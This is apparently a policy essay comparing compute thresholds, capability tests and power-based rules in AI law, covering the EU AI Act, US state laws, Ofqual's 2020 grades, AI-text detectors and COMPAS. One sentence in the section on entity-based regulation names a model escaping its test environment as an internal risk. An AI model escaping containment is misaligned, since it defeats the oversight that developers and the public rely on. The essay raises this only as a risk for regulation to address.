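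*Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (Ord, 2025) uses a 2024 estimate by the research group Epoch AI that the cost of training a model as good as GPT-4 was falling about fourfold a year. Some of that fall came from cheaper chips, which reduce the cost of each operation but not the number of operations. If chips improve by a factor of about 1.4 a year, better methods account for the remaining factor of 4/1.4, or nearly 3. The estimate is old for such a fast-moving field, so the table uses a range of values for *g* to show the computation needed to match a model that originally took 10^26 operations.

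| Years later | *g* = 2 | *g* = 3 | *g* = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 × 10^25 | 3.3 × 10^25 | 2.5 × 10^25 |
| 2 | 2.5 × 10^25 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 6.3 × 10^24 |
| 3 | 1.3 × 10^25 | 3.7 × 10^24 | 1.6 × 10^24 |
| 5 | 3.1 × 10^24 | 4.1 × 10^23 | 1.0 × 10^23 |

Biden's order appeared a little over three years ago. On the middle estimate, a developer can now train a model with less than 4 × 10^24 operations that would have taken 10^26 then. The new figure is below both the American and EU thresholds.

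These figures leave out *inference*, the computation a model performs each time someone uses it. Ord's rule of thumb is that using 10 times as much inference improves performance about as much as using 10^0.7 (roughly 5) times as much training computation. A model trained with 10^24 operations and given 10^4 times the usual inference therefore performs like one trained with 10^(24 + 4 × 0.7), or about 6 × 10^26, operations. Ord rounds this to 10^27.

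The two effects multiply. If users increase inference by a factor *n*, the training compute needed falls to *C*/(*g*^*t* × *n*^0.7). With *C* = 10^26, *g* = 3, *t* = 3 years and *n* = 100, this is 10^26/(27 × 25), or about 1.5 × 10^23. That is close to 10^23, the level at which the EU begins to treat a model as general-purpose.

This is a rough upper estimate of the erosion, because the two factors may partly count the same improvements and Ord warns that extra inference often stops helping after a point. Extra inference also helps most with tasks whose answers are easy to check, such as mathematics and programming. Finding software flaws is one of them, since an attempted break-in either works or fails. A pathogen design is harder to check without a laboratory, so the threshold probably erodes faster for cyberattacks than for biological weapons.

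New York closes part of this gap by counting the computation used for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, the later stages of training in which models learn to reason. But *Beyond Training* finds that none of the threshold regimes it reviews imposes any obligation based on inference. Ord points out that adding inference to the count would be awkward because the total would depend on how each customer used the model. A developer cannot know before release whether somebody will use 100 times the normal amount of computation on one attack.

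Capable models also spread beyond their developers' control. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, so users can remove its safeguards and no company can cut off access. In October 2026 Epoch AI put the best open-weight models six to seven months behind closed ones in cybersecurity. If that gap applied to Mythos, open-weight models would have matched it by about November 2026. Restricting Mythos would then have given defenders a valuable period of roughly half a year to repair the flaws it could find. Ord sees some reassurance in the fact that people who download a model that relies on heavy inference must pay for the computation themselves. That expense would deter a bored teenager more than a criminal gang.

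Fixed thresholds cover more and more models. CSIS reports that in May 2026 Epoch AI listed three models above 10^26 operations (Grok 3, Grok 4 and GPT-4.5) and around fifteen between 10^25 and 10^26. Such lists depend partly on estimates. Mythos was not among the three, and outsiders cannot easily tell whether Anthropic trained it with less computation or disclosed too little for anyone to count it. Maldonado cites Epoch AI's projection of about 30 notable models above 10^26 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030.

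A threshold can thus be too high for one purpose and too low for another. Legislators who worry about an absolute level of danger, such as useful help with a pathogen, need to lower it as training becomes more efficient, while those who want to regulate only the few leading developers need to raise it as training runs grow. Ansari cites a recommendation to raise the EU's threshold to 10^26, which would reduce paperwork for developers that have fallen behind the leaders but would also exempt some models more dangerous than any available when the Act became law.

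### Filters, capability tests and company-wide rules

Defenders of compute thresholds, including Heim and Koessler, mostly accept these criticisms but reply that a threshold only has to be a good first filter. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, add that how much harm a mistake does depends on what the rule requires. They distinguish rules on what developers may do with AI from rules on how they do it, such as registration requirements. A threshold that wrongly banned a model could do real damage, whereas one that wrongly required a developer to register would mostly create paperwork.

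This is a good answer to the complaint that thresholds cover too many models, but it doesn't help with dangerous models below the threshold, which never enter the filter. The EU handles these best because the Commission can designate such a model individually and can amend the threshold without a new law. The European Commission's *Recital 111* calls for adjusting the threshold as algorithms and hardware improve, and for supplementing it with benchmarks, which are standard tests of ability. California legislators considered having the attorney general report on dangerous smaller developers but dropped the idea. Even with those reports, they would have had to pass another law before the state could regulate any of those developers.

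An earlier version of New York's law covered some smaller models. It included *distilled* models, which a developer trains on the output of a larger model, if they cost at least $5 million. CSIS links this provision to concern about DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that purportedly cost only $6 million. The March 2026 amendments removed the provision. CSIS sees some sense in the removal, since a law that named distillation would miss small, powerful models made in other ways. But without a power to designate such models, New York was left with no way to reach them.

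Maldonado would replace the fixed number with a definition based on the relevant capabilities, which the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) would update. CAISI already tests models before release under agreements with five leading companies. Testing models directly avoids the calculation above, because a model that can design a pathogen is dangerous however little computation it took. Deciding which models to test, and how, is difficult. *Beyond Training* notes that a modest model can become a powerful agent once someone gives it tools and a lasting memory, so a test of the model alone may miss what a user could do with it.

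On 12 June 2026 the United States acted on capability without an agreed test, using export controls to stop people who were not US citizens from using Mythos and another Anthropic model, Fable. The government needed no estimate of training compute and could act within weeks of seeing what Mythos could do. But developers could not have known in advance what result would lead to such an order, so it fails Schuett's requirement that people can tell without great effort whether a rule applies to them. Developers can plan around a compute threshold, although it is a worse measure of danger.

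Entity-based regulation needs neither a compute count nor a capability test. Ball and Ramakrishnan's proposal, based on annual research spending, would keep covering a leading developer even if its next model needed a tenth of the computation. It also suits risks that arise inside the company, such as the theft of weights or a model that escapes its test environment, because the duties don't depend on a particular product. The American state laws have moved partly towards this approach. The revenue test in California and New York is entity-based, and New York requires large developers to send the state a summary of risks from their internal use of models, normally every three months. Michigan's House Bill 4668 has no compute threshold, according to Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow*. It would cover any company that had spent at least $100 million in the past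 year and $5 million on a single model.

Spending is a better test than revenue for this purpose. A new company that has raised billions but sells almost nothing may be training one of the world's most capable models, yet it would not be a "large" developer in New York. It would still have to report serious incidents, but the Act's main penalty clause applies only to large developers, so the company appears to face no fine under that clause for failing to report.

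Even a spending test misses a small team that adapts an open-weight model for a few million dollars. Under Ball and Ramakrishnan's approach, regulators accept this risk on the assumption that the most dangerous abilities will appear first at the largest companies. The assumption has been reasonable so far, and those companies' lead gives regulators a chance to learn about a new danger before it spreads. But the lead is now only months, so the companies' test findings help the hospital only if somebody passes them on to the people who have to repair its software.

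## Which parts of the EU AI Act follow power, and which follow capability?

The EU AI Act covers both powerful models and the use of AI by employers, schools and the police, whereas California and New York wrote laws about powerful models and left those institutions to other legislation. The Act's rules on AI *systems*, the products people use, depend mostly on what a system is for, while its rules on general-purpose *models* depend on what a model can do. Both sets of rules can apply to one piece of software, because a recruiter's ranking program is a system and the language model inside it may be a general-purpose model.

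### A chapter added late

The European Commission's original proposal, from April 2021, covered only AI systems. It banned a few uses, set strict requirements for high-risk ones, and required companies to disclose some others, for example by telling people that they were talking to a chatbot. It set no requirements for most uses. This approach suited single-purpose products better than language models. The legal scholar Nathalie Smuha notes in *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. and Council of June 13, 2024* (2025) that the first draft did not cover general-purpose models, which were added after generative AI had spread rapidly.

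National governments agreed on a version of the Act with provisions on general-purpose AI in December 2022, a few days after OpenAI released ChatGPT. The European Parliament's version of June 2023 put specific duties on the developers of the underlying models. That November, France, Germany and Italy argued for leaving such models to codes of conduct. In December 2023, negotiators agreed on two tiers of binding duties, with a code of practice as one way to meet them.

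In the lower tier, providers of general-purpose models must document their models, publish a summary of the training data, follow a copyright policy, and tell companies that build on a model what it can and cannot do. Open-source models get some exemptions. Providers of the most capable models, those with systemic risk, must also test for serious risks and reduce them. The lower tier follows capability too, because the Act defines a general-purpose model by whether it can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks.

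The EU AI Act covers general-purpose AI in a separate chapter, which puts duties on the developer and none on a bakery that asks a chatbot to write its menu. If legislators had instead added general-purpose AI to the list of high-risk uses, the bakery would have been using a high-risk system.

### Where power is the stated reason

Legislators cited unequal power most plainly when justifying Article 5(1)(f), which bans AI that infers people's emotions at work or in education. In *Recital 44*, reproduced on the European Commission's website, they doubted the science because people express emotions differently across cultures and situations, and they feared that unreliable readings would lead to discrimination. Those objections apply equally to a shop that infers its customers' emotions from their faces, but the Act permits the shop's system and classes it as high-risk. Work and education differ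 because of the "imbalance of power" there, which makes an intrusive system more likely to lead to unfavourable treatment. The ban exempts systems used for medical or safety reasons, such as therapy.

Even this rule has a technical condition, since the Commission interprets the ban as covering only systems that use biometric data, such as a face or a voice. Software that scores the tone of typed emails falls outside the ban, although the employer has the same power over the person who wrote them. It would probably count as high-risk instead. The Platform Work Directive's ban on processing data about a worker's emotional state is not limited to biometric data.

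The newest ban follows capability. Since 2 December 2026 the Act has prohibited AI systems that generate realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act, bars a provider from selling a system for that purpose. It also bars the sale of any system whose design, training or capabilities make such images a foreseeable and reproducible result, unless the provider has reasonable safeguards. A victim may never have met the person who made the image, so a rule about employers or schools would not help her. The ban has no compute threshold, so it covers small image generators that any threshold would miss.

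Power appears again in Article 7, which sets out how the Commission can add to the list of high-risk uses. The article, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, lists eleven criteria for judging a new use. One is how far people depend on the outcome, in particular because they cannot reasonably opt out for practical or legal reasons. Another is the extent of any power imbalance between them and the deployer, or of their vulnerability to the deployer because of status, authority, knowledge, economic or social circumstances, or age. The Commission must also consider whether an outcome is easy to reverse and whether EU law already offers effective redress.

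The criteria in Article 7 come close to covering whether a person can leave a relationship and contest a decision. None covers whether the people affected can act together, so a workforce with a strong union and one with no representation would be treated much the same. Article 7's wording on vulnerability is still better than that of the Act's ban on exploiting vulnerable people, because it is based on a person's position in relation to whoever uses the system.

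However, an imbalance of power is not enough to put a use on the list. The use must also fall within one of the eight existing areas and be at least as risky as the uses the Act already covers, and the Commission must weigh the system's benefits. Only new legislation can add a powerful party's use of AI in any other area. Within the eight areas, the Commission adds uses by delegated act, which is secondary legislation that Parliament or the national governments can block within three months. The Commission can designate an individual model as having systemic risk much more quickly. The list has not changed since the Act's adoption.

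### Sorting the high-risk list

A system can become high-risk in two ways. The first is through product safety, when the AI is, or is a safety component of, a product that already needs an outside inspection, such as a lift or a medical device. This route does not depend on power. The second is through Annex III, which lists specific uses in eight areas. The table sorts these areas by the reason that best explains their inclusion. The Act does not sort them this way, and some entries have more than one reason.

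| Area | Best explanation | Main listed uses |
|---|---|---|
| Biometrics | Technical function | Identifying people at a distance, sorting them by sensitive traits, inferring emotions |
| Critical infrastructure | Safety | Safety components for digital networks, road traffic, water, gas, heating and electricity |
| Education | Power | Admission, marking, choosing a level of education, detecting cheating in tests |
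| Employment | Power | Recruitment, promotion, dismissal, some allocation of tasks, monitoring |
| Essential services | Power, and safety for emergency calls | Public benefits, credit scores, life and health insurance, emergency dispatch |
| Law enforcement | Power | Judging evidence, predicting offending, profiling suspects |
| Migration and borders | Power | Assessing risks, examining asylum and visa applications |
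| Justice and elections | Power for courts, influence for elections | Assisting judges, influencing how people vote |

Power explains four areas and most of two others. In essential services, that power comes more from dependence than from authority, since a benefits office cannot give a claimant orders. On its *Essential Services* page, the European Commission justifies the entry on public benefits by the effect benefits decisions can have on a person's livelihood. Elections fit none of the three explanations well, because a campaign that targets voters with AI has no authority over them and endangers nobody's physical safety.

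The biometrics entries apply whether a police force, a stadium or a shop runs the system. Statewatch's *Annex I*, a civil liberties group's reprint of the list, shows that these entries exclude systems that only confirm a person's claimed identity. A fingerprint clock at a factory gate is therefore excluded, although a worker who refuses to use it may lose her job. A rule based on power would have treated the factory's clock differently from the fingerprint lock on a person's own phone.

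The employment entries on the list follow power closely but still leave gaps. In its draft guidelines of 19 May 2026, the European Commission cites the structural asymmetry of power between employers and workers as a reason for including employment. One entry covers recruitment, including targeted job advertisements, and so protects applicants, whom traditional labour law often neglects. The other covers decisions on pay and conditions, promotion and dismissal, as well as monitoring and evaluation, but it covers task allocation only if the system uses a person's behaviour or traits. A program that gives the fastest picker the best shifts is on the list, but one that changes everyone's shifts at a day's notice to match customer orders probably isn't, though it may disrupt their lives more.

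Several entries also apply only when the system evaluates a "natural person", meaning a human being rather than a company. The draft guidelines give the example of a business owner who personally backs a loan to her company. A system that assesses her for that loan falls outside the credit-scoring entry because the company is the main beneficiary. She may still lose her house if the company fails, and she depends on the bank as much as a mortgage applicant does.

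### What puts a tool on or off the list

Within an area, the Act classifies a system by its intended purpose. A program that ranks applicants for an employer is high-risk, but one that helps an applicant tailor her CV is not. A rule based on power relationships would give the same result.

Under the draft guidelines, human involvement does not change a system's classification, so a provider cannot remove it from the EU's list by adding an instruction that a person must check the output. By contrast, New York's hiring law and the GDPR's Article 22 both depend on how far people make the decision themselves.

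However, it can use an exemption. Under Article 6(3), as set out on the European Commission's *Article 6* page, a system on the list is not high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm, including because it does not materially influence the outcome of decisions. The provider must show that the system does one of four things:

- It performs a narrow procedural task, such as detecting duplicate documents.
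- It improves the result of work that a person has already finished, for example by polishing a text.
- It detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing a person's completed assessment unless someone reviews it properly. For example, it might flag that a teacher has marked one class unusually harshly.
- It prepares for an assessment, for example by indexing files.

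The examples in the draft guidelines show where the Commission would draw the line.

| Setting | Not high-risk | High-risk |
|---|---|---|
| Job applications | Helps an applicant tailor a CV | Ranks applicants for an employer |
| School admission | Sorts applications by the grade applied for | Evaluates which applicants are suitable |
| Visa files | Scans documents and puts them in fixed folders | Marks documents as "useful" or "less useful" |
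| Public benefits | Shows an official the relevant law and guidelines | Recommends a decision on the claim |
| Lending | Assesses a company from its accounts | Scores a person's creditworthiness |

The CV and lending examples depend on who uses the tool or whom it assesses, and neither needs the exemption. In the other rows, the same school or office has the same power over the same person, so power cannot explain the difference. The exemption depends on how much the tool contributes to the decision. This is a reasonable way to spare harmless software, and a rule based only on power relationships would need something similar to avoid regulating every spellchecker in a ministry.

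Summarization tools will be the hard cases. A tool that condenses a forty-page asylum file into one page makes no recommendation, but an official who reads only that page won't see what the tool left out. Under the guidelines, a visa tool does not qualify for the narrow-task exemption if it filters out or hides documents, and the same reasoning could exclude a tool whose summaries omit important facts.

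The exemption never applies to a system that *profiles* people. Profiling means processing personal data automatically to evaluate someone, for instance to predict their work performance, health or reliability. Merely grouping people by age or height isn't necessarily profiling, and neither is using a customs program to assess whether a shipment breaks the rules. But a program that scores job applicants or warehouse pickers profiles them, so it remains high-risk however small a part the score plays in the decision.

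In one example from the guidelines, a company uses AI to check whether its recruiters' decisions depart from its usual patterns. This use might qualify for the exemption, but not if the system also evaluates the recruiters' personal characteristics, because that is profiling. The profiling exception therefore protects recruiters as employees, even though they hold power over applicants.

The exemption's main weakness is that the provider decides whether it applies. New York's experience with letting employers make this kind of decision is discouraging, though the EU requires more documentation. The provider must write down its assessment before selling the system, enter the system in an EU database, and give the assessment to national authorities on request. Under the guidelines, providers should also read the four conditions narrowly and assess linked components as a whole, so a vendor can't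 split a ranking program into harmless-looking modules. The 2026 amendments kept registration but removed the short summary of the provider's reasons from the public entry, so an applicant could learn that a vendor had claimed an exemption but not why.

### Duties from product safety law

Power explains much of the list in Annex III but few of the duties attached to it, most of which fall on the provider. Before selling a ranking program, a provider must manage its risks, examine the training data for bias, write technical documentation, make the program log its operation, design it so that people can oversee it, and ensure that it is accurate and secure. For nearly all Annex III uses, the provider then checks its own compliance, signs a declaration and adds the CE mark, a label also used on toys sold in Europe. Some biometric systems need an outside inspector.

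This approach works well when the manufacturer, the buyer and the person at risk want the same thing, as they do with the safety of a lift. But an employer and a warehouse picker may want different things from a program that rates workers. According to the draft guidelines, the requirements exist so that systems perform "accurately and as intended" and so that someone has assessed and reduced the risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. A program that correctly identifies the slowest twentieth of the workforce every week could meet the requirements, and a manager who dismisses those people would be using it as intended.

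The vendor must consider fundamental rights, and checking for bias protects workers from real harm. But a vendor doesn't know whether the warehouse has a works council, how hard it is to find another job nearby, or whether anyone can meet the targets without injury. The employer knows these things, but the Act requires less of employers. They must follow the vendor's instructions, have trained people oversee the system, monitor how it works, keep its logs for at least six months, and tell people that it is used in decisions about them.

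Four other provisions are closer to relationship-based regulation. The first, Article 26(7), applies only to employers, who must inform affected workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at work (European Commission, *Article 26*). This is weaker than a German works council's right to withhold agreement or a French committee's right to give an opinion first. Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 92* page shows that legislators wanted the notice to fill gaps where existing consultation law does not apply. EU consultation law generally covers companies with at least 50 employees or workplaces with at least 20. Staff at a 15-person warehouse would gain a right to be told about the system, but not to be consulted on it.

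Article 27 requires some deployers to assess a high-risk system's effect on fundamental rights before first using it. They must describe who will be affected, what could go wrong, who will oversee the system, and how people can complain. The duty covers public bodies, private companies that provide public services, lenders that use credit scoring, and companies that price life or health insurance. Most private employers are exempt. The duty therefore does not follow the size of the power imbalance, since a town council with 40 staff would have to assess its recruitment software and a retailer with 100,000 staff would not. The 2026 amendments keep the duty but address some of the employers' complaint about overlapping paperwork. They let deployers refer to an existing data protection assessment instead of repeating it, and ask the EU's AI Office to write a questionnaire for deployers.

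The right to an explanation in Article 86 also applies to private employers. Under the official text, reprinted in Springlex's *Article 86 Right to explanation of individual decision-making*, a person can ask a deployer what part a high-risk system played in a decision about them and what the main elements of the decision were. The deployer must have based the decision on the system's output, and the decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The right covers every area of Annex III except critical infrastructure.

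The European consumer organisation BEUC, which had called for this right, argues in *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that explanations must enable people to challenge decisions effectively. An opinion article published by AlgoSoc is more doubtful, because the right covers only high-risk systems and is overshadowed by the similar right in the GDPR. Article 86 has one clear advantage over the GDPR's rule, because it also covers decisions that are not solely automated. A driver like those who sued Uber could ask for an explanation even if staff had genuinely reviewed her case. But Article 86 does not give her the rights to review and correction that the Platform Work Directive adds.

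Article 2(11) may be the Act's most important provision for workers, although it gives them no rights directly. It lets the EU and its member countries keep or adopt laws on employers' use of AI that are more favourable to workers, and allow collective agreements that go further. Without this clause, a vendor might argue that a German works council's power over monitoring software conflicts with the vendor's right to sell an approved product, because the Act sets uniform rules across the EU. The clause makes the Act a minimum standard for workers. It also lets labour law settle questions that product rules handle badly, such as what targets are bearable. The Act has no equally broad clause for students or benefit claimants, although countries keep their general powers over education.

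### Capability rules first, power rules later

Most of the rules that follow power do not apply yet. The duties on high-risk systems were due to start on 2 August 2026, but Parliament voted on 16 June to postpone them and the governments agreed on 29 June. The amending regulation was signed on 8 July, appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 24 July and took effect on 27 July. These dates come from the regulation itself, because the European Parliament's research service gives a different adoption date, 29 May.

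| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The original bans, including emotion inference at work and in education |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties on providers of general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | Enforcement of those duties; right to an explanation |
| 2 December 2026 | Ban on AI that generates non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material |
| 2 December 2027 | Duties for high-risk uses in Annex III |
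| 2 August 2028 | Duties for high-risk AI in regulated products |

The European Parliament and Council justify the delay in the regulation's preamble by citing missing technical standards and the late creation of national authorities. Standards matter because a vendor that follows an official one is presumed to comply. The European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and by October 2026 only one of the standards for high-risk systems had appeared, on quality management, according to the European Parliament's research service. The Commission has not requested standards for general-purpose models. It points their developers to the code of practice instead and supervises them itself, so neither problem delayed the capability rules.

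The reasons given for the delay justify postponing the vendor's duties better than the employer's. A vendor may need a standard to know how accurate a ranking program must be, but an employer doesn't need one to tell its staff that it is about to use the program. Legislators postponed the duty to notify workers too because it is in the same chapter as the technical requirements. If the duty were in a labour law, as similar duties in Germany and France are, legislators would not have had to postpone it until engineers agreed on standards.

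The right to an explanation already formally applies, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86*, but it is probably of little use before December 2027. Under Article 111, the Act's high-risk rules generally apply to a system that was on the market before 2 December 2027 only if its design changes significantly after that date. Every ranking program in use today was on the market before then, so an employer that refuses to explain a rejection now has a strong argument that the duty doesn't apply to it yet.

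Article 111 also limits the rules after 2027. If a vendor has lawfully sold one copy of a program before the deadline, it can keep selling copies of the same type and model without meeting the new requirements, provided the design stays the same. An employer could buy one in 2029 and not have to notify its staff under the Act. Few products may stay exempt for long, because vendors update software often, and replacing the language model inside a ranking program would probably count as a significant change. But whether the rules apply still depends on the product's age, whereas a labour law that took effect on the same day would cover every employer, however old its software was.

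The 2026 regulation also gave the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, more responsibility for systems built on them. If one company makes both a model and a recruitment program based on it, the AI Office alone supervises that company's program, but an employer that buys the program still answers to a national authority. The regulator that understands the model can therefore also see what its developer sells to employers. However, an applicant's complaint about one rejection may involve the AI Office in Brussels for the software and an authority in her own country for the employer's conduct.

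Public authorities get the longest transition. Providers and deployers of high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design never changes, which ends the exemption for older systems in this group. Until then, a prison or immigration office can keep using a system it bought before December 2027 on people who have no other authority to turn to.

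## Do relationship rules protect people in schools, prisons and immigration systems?

Labour law assumes that a worker can leave her job, even if leaving would cause her serious hardship. A twelve-year-old must attend school, a prisoner cannot leave, and an asylum seeker who goes home gives up the protection she came for. These people also have few ways to act together. Pupils and asylum applicants rarely have anything like a union, and in 1977 the US Supreme Court let North Carolina's prisons stop inmates from recruiting other inmates to their union. All three groups therefore lack a real equivalent of the works councils and staff committees that give labour law much of its force.

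Prisons, border agencies and most schools are also part of the state, so the government that runs them proposes the laws that bind them, and it can leave its own agencies out. A warehouse operator, by contrast, has to follow whatever labour law parliament passes.

### England's 2020 exam grades

In March 2020 the British government cancelled that summer's exams in England because of the pandemic. Students due to sit A levels, the exams that decide most university places, would instead get the grade they would probably have achieved. Ofqual, the exam regulator, asked schools to predict every student's grade in each subject and to rank the students in that subject from strongest to weakest. Ministers wanted national results to stay close to those of earlier years, but the teachers' predictions were much higher, so Ofqual replaced most of them with grades calculated by a formula.

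The formula worked out what share of a school's students should get each grade in a subject. In simplified form, it was:

share = *C* + *r* × (*q* − *p*)

Here *C* is the share of the school's students who got that grade in recent years. The term *q* is the share expected to get it this year, based on the students' earlier exam results, and *p* is the share expected in the recent years on the same basis. The term *r* is the proportion of students whose earlier results were on record. Suppose 20% of a school's past history students got an A, the expected share was 22% then and is 25% now, and every student has earlier results. The formula gives 20 + (25 − 22), or 23%. In a class of 30 that is about seven As, which went to the seven students the teachers had ranked highest. The eighth student got a B regardless of the quality of her work. A final adjustment kept the national totals steady.

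The method was unreliable for small classes, so Ofqual used the teachers' grades alone where a school had entered about five students or fewer, and combined them with the method's results for classes of up to about 15. At private schools, which teach more small classes, the share of A and A* grades rose by 4.7 percentage points that year, compared with 0.3 points at sixth-form and further education colleges.

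Students received their results on 13 August. According to Tes' *A levels 2020* (2020), the formula lowered 39.1% of teachers' grades and raised 2.26%, and 3.5% fell by two grades or more. Teachers had proposed an A or A* in 37.7% of cases, and students got one in 27.6%. Ofqual's *Annex Q* (2020) describes the adjustments as similar overall across socio-economic groups. Better-off students lost more at the top grades, and poorer students at the lower ones.

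A student could do almost nothing to contest her grade. She could not challenge her place in the ranking, and only her school could appeal, on narrow grounds such as faulty data. Ofqual also maintained that the GDPR's limits on automated decisions did not apply, because teachers' judgements had gone into the result. After street protests, threats of legal action and a similar reversal in Scotland, Ofqual and the government abandoned the formula on 17 August. Each student then received the higher of the teacher's grade and the calculated one, according to Ofqual's *Summer 2020 results analysis* (2020).

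The teachers' grades were not accurate either, and universities had to find room for many more students than planned. The formula was probably better at forecasting national results. Its fault was that it judged individual students by their school's record, and nobody had a duty to hear them out. It lasted only four days because it upset hundreds of thousands of families at once, many of whom could vote and get press attention.

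Ofqual's grading formula would have been hard to classify under the EU's AI Act, had the Act applied in England. The Act lists grading systems as high-risk, but the European Commission's 2025 guidance on what counts as AI excludes some basic statistical prediction, and a lawyer could argue that this exclusion covered the formula. A compute threshold would have missed it. A rule for any exam authority that awards grades would have applied whether the authority used a formula, a spreadsheet or a language model.

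### Accused by a detector

Schools and universities now use AI-text detectors, programs that estimate whether a chatbot wrote a student's essay. Many early detectors measured how predictable the wording was, since language models tend to choose likely words. People writing in a second language often do the same. *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers* (Liang, Yuksekgonul, Mao and colleagues, 2023) tested seven detectors on 91 human-written essays from an English-language test. On average, the detectors attributed 61% of these essays to AI, though they were nearly always right about essays by American eighth-graders. After ChatGPT enriched the vocabulary of the test essays, the average fell to about 12%.

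The best detectors have improved a great deal since then, so the 2023 figure no longer describes them. In *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, Jabarian and Imas (2025) tested detectors on nearly 2,000 human-written passages and on AI-written counterparts. Pangram, a commercial tool, almost never mistook human writing for AI writing or the reverse, even on short passages and on AI text that another program had altered to avoid detection. An open-source detector performed badly. Students don't choose which detector their university uses, so some may still be judged by a poor one.

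Small error rates can also lead to many false accusations. Vanderbilt University switched off the AI detector from Turnitin, a company that sells plagiarism software, in August 2023. It estimated that a 1% false-alarm rate would wrongly flag about 750 of the 75,000 papers it submitted in a year. Australian Catholic University dropped the same tool in March 2025. It had recorded nearly 6,000 misconduct cases in 2024, about 90% of them involving AI, and had dismissed around a quarter of all referrals after investigation, according to Australia's ABC News. Some students waited months for a result, and a few were applying for jobs at the time.

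A more accurate detector would spare most of these students, but it could leave the rest worse off, because staff who have never seen the tool make a mistake have little reason to believe a student who says it has made one. The right to see and answer the evidence therefore matters even with a good detector. Some existing rules offer similar protection whatever software an institution uses. In *Goss v. Lopez* (1975), the US Supreme Court held that a public school pupil facing even a short suspension must hear the charge and the evidence and have a chance to give her side. In England and Wales, a university student who has exhausted her university's own appeals can go to an independent adjudicator.

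The AI Act offers less protection. The European Commission's *Education and vocational training* page justifies the education category on the ground that these systems can affect a person's education and ability to earn a living, and a misconduct finding can affect both. But the entry on cheating covers only monitoring during tests. Under the European Commission's draft guidelines, a tool that checks homework or essays for plagiarism or improper collaboration falls outside the entry, because nobody monitors students live while they do such work. A detector applied to coursework would probably fall outside it for the same reason, even where the coursework determines the degree.

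Another example in the guidelines is harder to defend. A human invigilator suspects a student of cheating in an online exam, and an AI system analyses the student's keystrokes and mouse movements and reports that they are consistent with cheating. The Commission would exempt the system on the grounds that it improves the result of a completed human activity. But the invigilator has only a suspicion before seeing the report, and using keystrokes to assess a person's conduct looks very much like profiling, which ought to rule out any exemption.

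### Duties that begin with detention

In American constitutional law, custody is one of the clearest examples of a relationship that triggers legal duties. J. W. Gamble, a Texas prisoner, sued over his medical care after a bale of cotton fell on him at work and hurt his back. In *Estelle v. Gamble* (1976), the Supreme Court held that deliberate indifference to a prisoner's serious medical needs is cruel and unusual punishment. Prisoners depend on the prison for treatment, and if it does not treat them, nobody will. Gamble lost, because staff had seen him 17 times and the Court considered any failings malpractice at most.

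*DeShaney v. Winnebago County* (1989) limited the duty to protect. Social workers in Wisconsin had received repeated reports that a father was beating his small son, Joshua DeShaney, but left the boy at home. The father then beat him so badly that he suffered permanent brain damage. The Supreme Court held that the county had no constitutional duty to protect Joshua from his father. The state has such a duty when it restricts a person's freedom, as in prison, not merely because it knows he is in danger. Most lower courts have since held that compulsory schooling does not restrict children enough to create the duty.

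Rules based on custody are simple to apply, since a person is either in custody or not, but the protection they give can be modest. Under *Farmer v. Brennan* (1994), an official is liable only if he actually knew of a serious risk and disregarded it. If a prison's software sorts requests to see a doctor and puts a man with chest pains at the bottom of the list, an officer who trusts the list may not know of any risk. The man's family would then struggle to show deliberate indifference, even though the prison chose the software. The European Court of Human Rights puts more of the burden on the state. When someone enters custody healthy and comes out injured, the authorities have to give a convincing explanation. The presumption of employment for platform workers similarly puts the burden on the platform.

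Detention also takes rights away. The Supreme Court held in *Hudson v. Palmer* (1984) that prisoners have no reasonable expectation of privacy in their cells, and prisons may generally record calls if they give notice. Detention therefore obliges a prison to treat a detainee's illness but also allows it to listen to her phone calls.

### Two facts about a defendant

COMPAS is a commercial program that American courts and prisons use to estimate whether a person will reoffend, and its developer has kept the exact method secret. Dressel and Farid (2018), in *The accuracy, fairness, and limits of predicting recidivism*, compared its predictions for 7,214 defendants in Broward County, Florida, with what those people did over the next two years. COMPAS was right about 65% of the time, while a formula using only a defendant's age and number of previous convictions was right about 67% of the time.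 Dressel and Farid also asked people recruited online, who weren't required to have expertise in criminal justice, to make predictions from short descriptions of a subset of the defendants. Their pooled answers were also right 67% of the time.

The two-fact formula was no fairer than COMPAS. Among defendants who did not reoffend, COMPAS wrongly labelled about 45% of Black defendants and about 24% of white defendants as likely to reoffend, and the formula produced a similar gap.

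Lin, Jung, Goel and colleagues later reproduced the result in *The limits of human predictions of recidivism* (2020), but found that people did worse without immediate feedback, which judges never get. Without that feedback, statistical tools had a clear advantage. This is a reason to use a formula rather than an unaided guess, but not a reason to keep the formula secret.

Secrecy makes a risk score harder for a defendant to challenge. Eric Loomis, whom a Wisconsin court sentenced to six years in prison, argued that he could not challenge his COMPAS score without knowing how the program had weighed his answers. In 2016 the state's supreme court let judges keep considering the scores, as long as the score did not decide the sentence and the report included written warnings about its limits. Loomis could have checked the two-fact formula's calculation by hand.

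The exam formula and COMPAS support the claim that simple tools do serious harm where power is unequal. Students lost university places because of the formula, and COMPAS can lengthen a prison sentence, yet a capability-based rule would cover neither. Capability still makes a difference, because a formula that uses two facts can score a prisoner but can't listen to him.

### Listening to every call

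Prisons used to record far more calls than staff could listen to, so most went unexamined. Language models remove that limit. Kevin Elder, president of the prison phone company Securus, told *MIT Technology Review* in December 2025 that the company had trained one of its models on seven years of calls from Texas prisons and had spent the past year testing its tools on live conversations. Staff review the passages the software flags.

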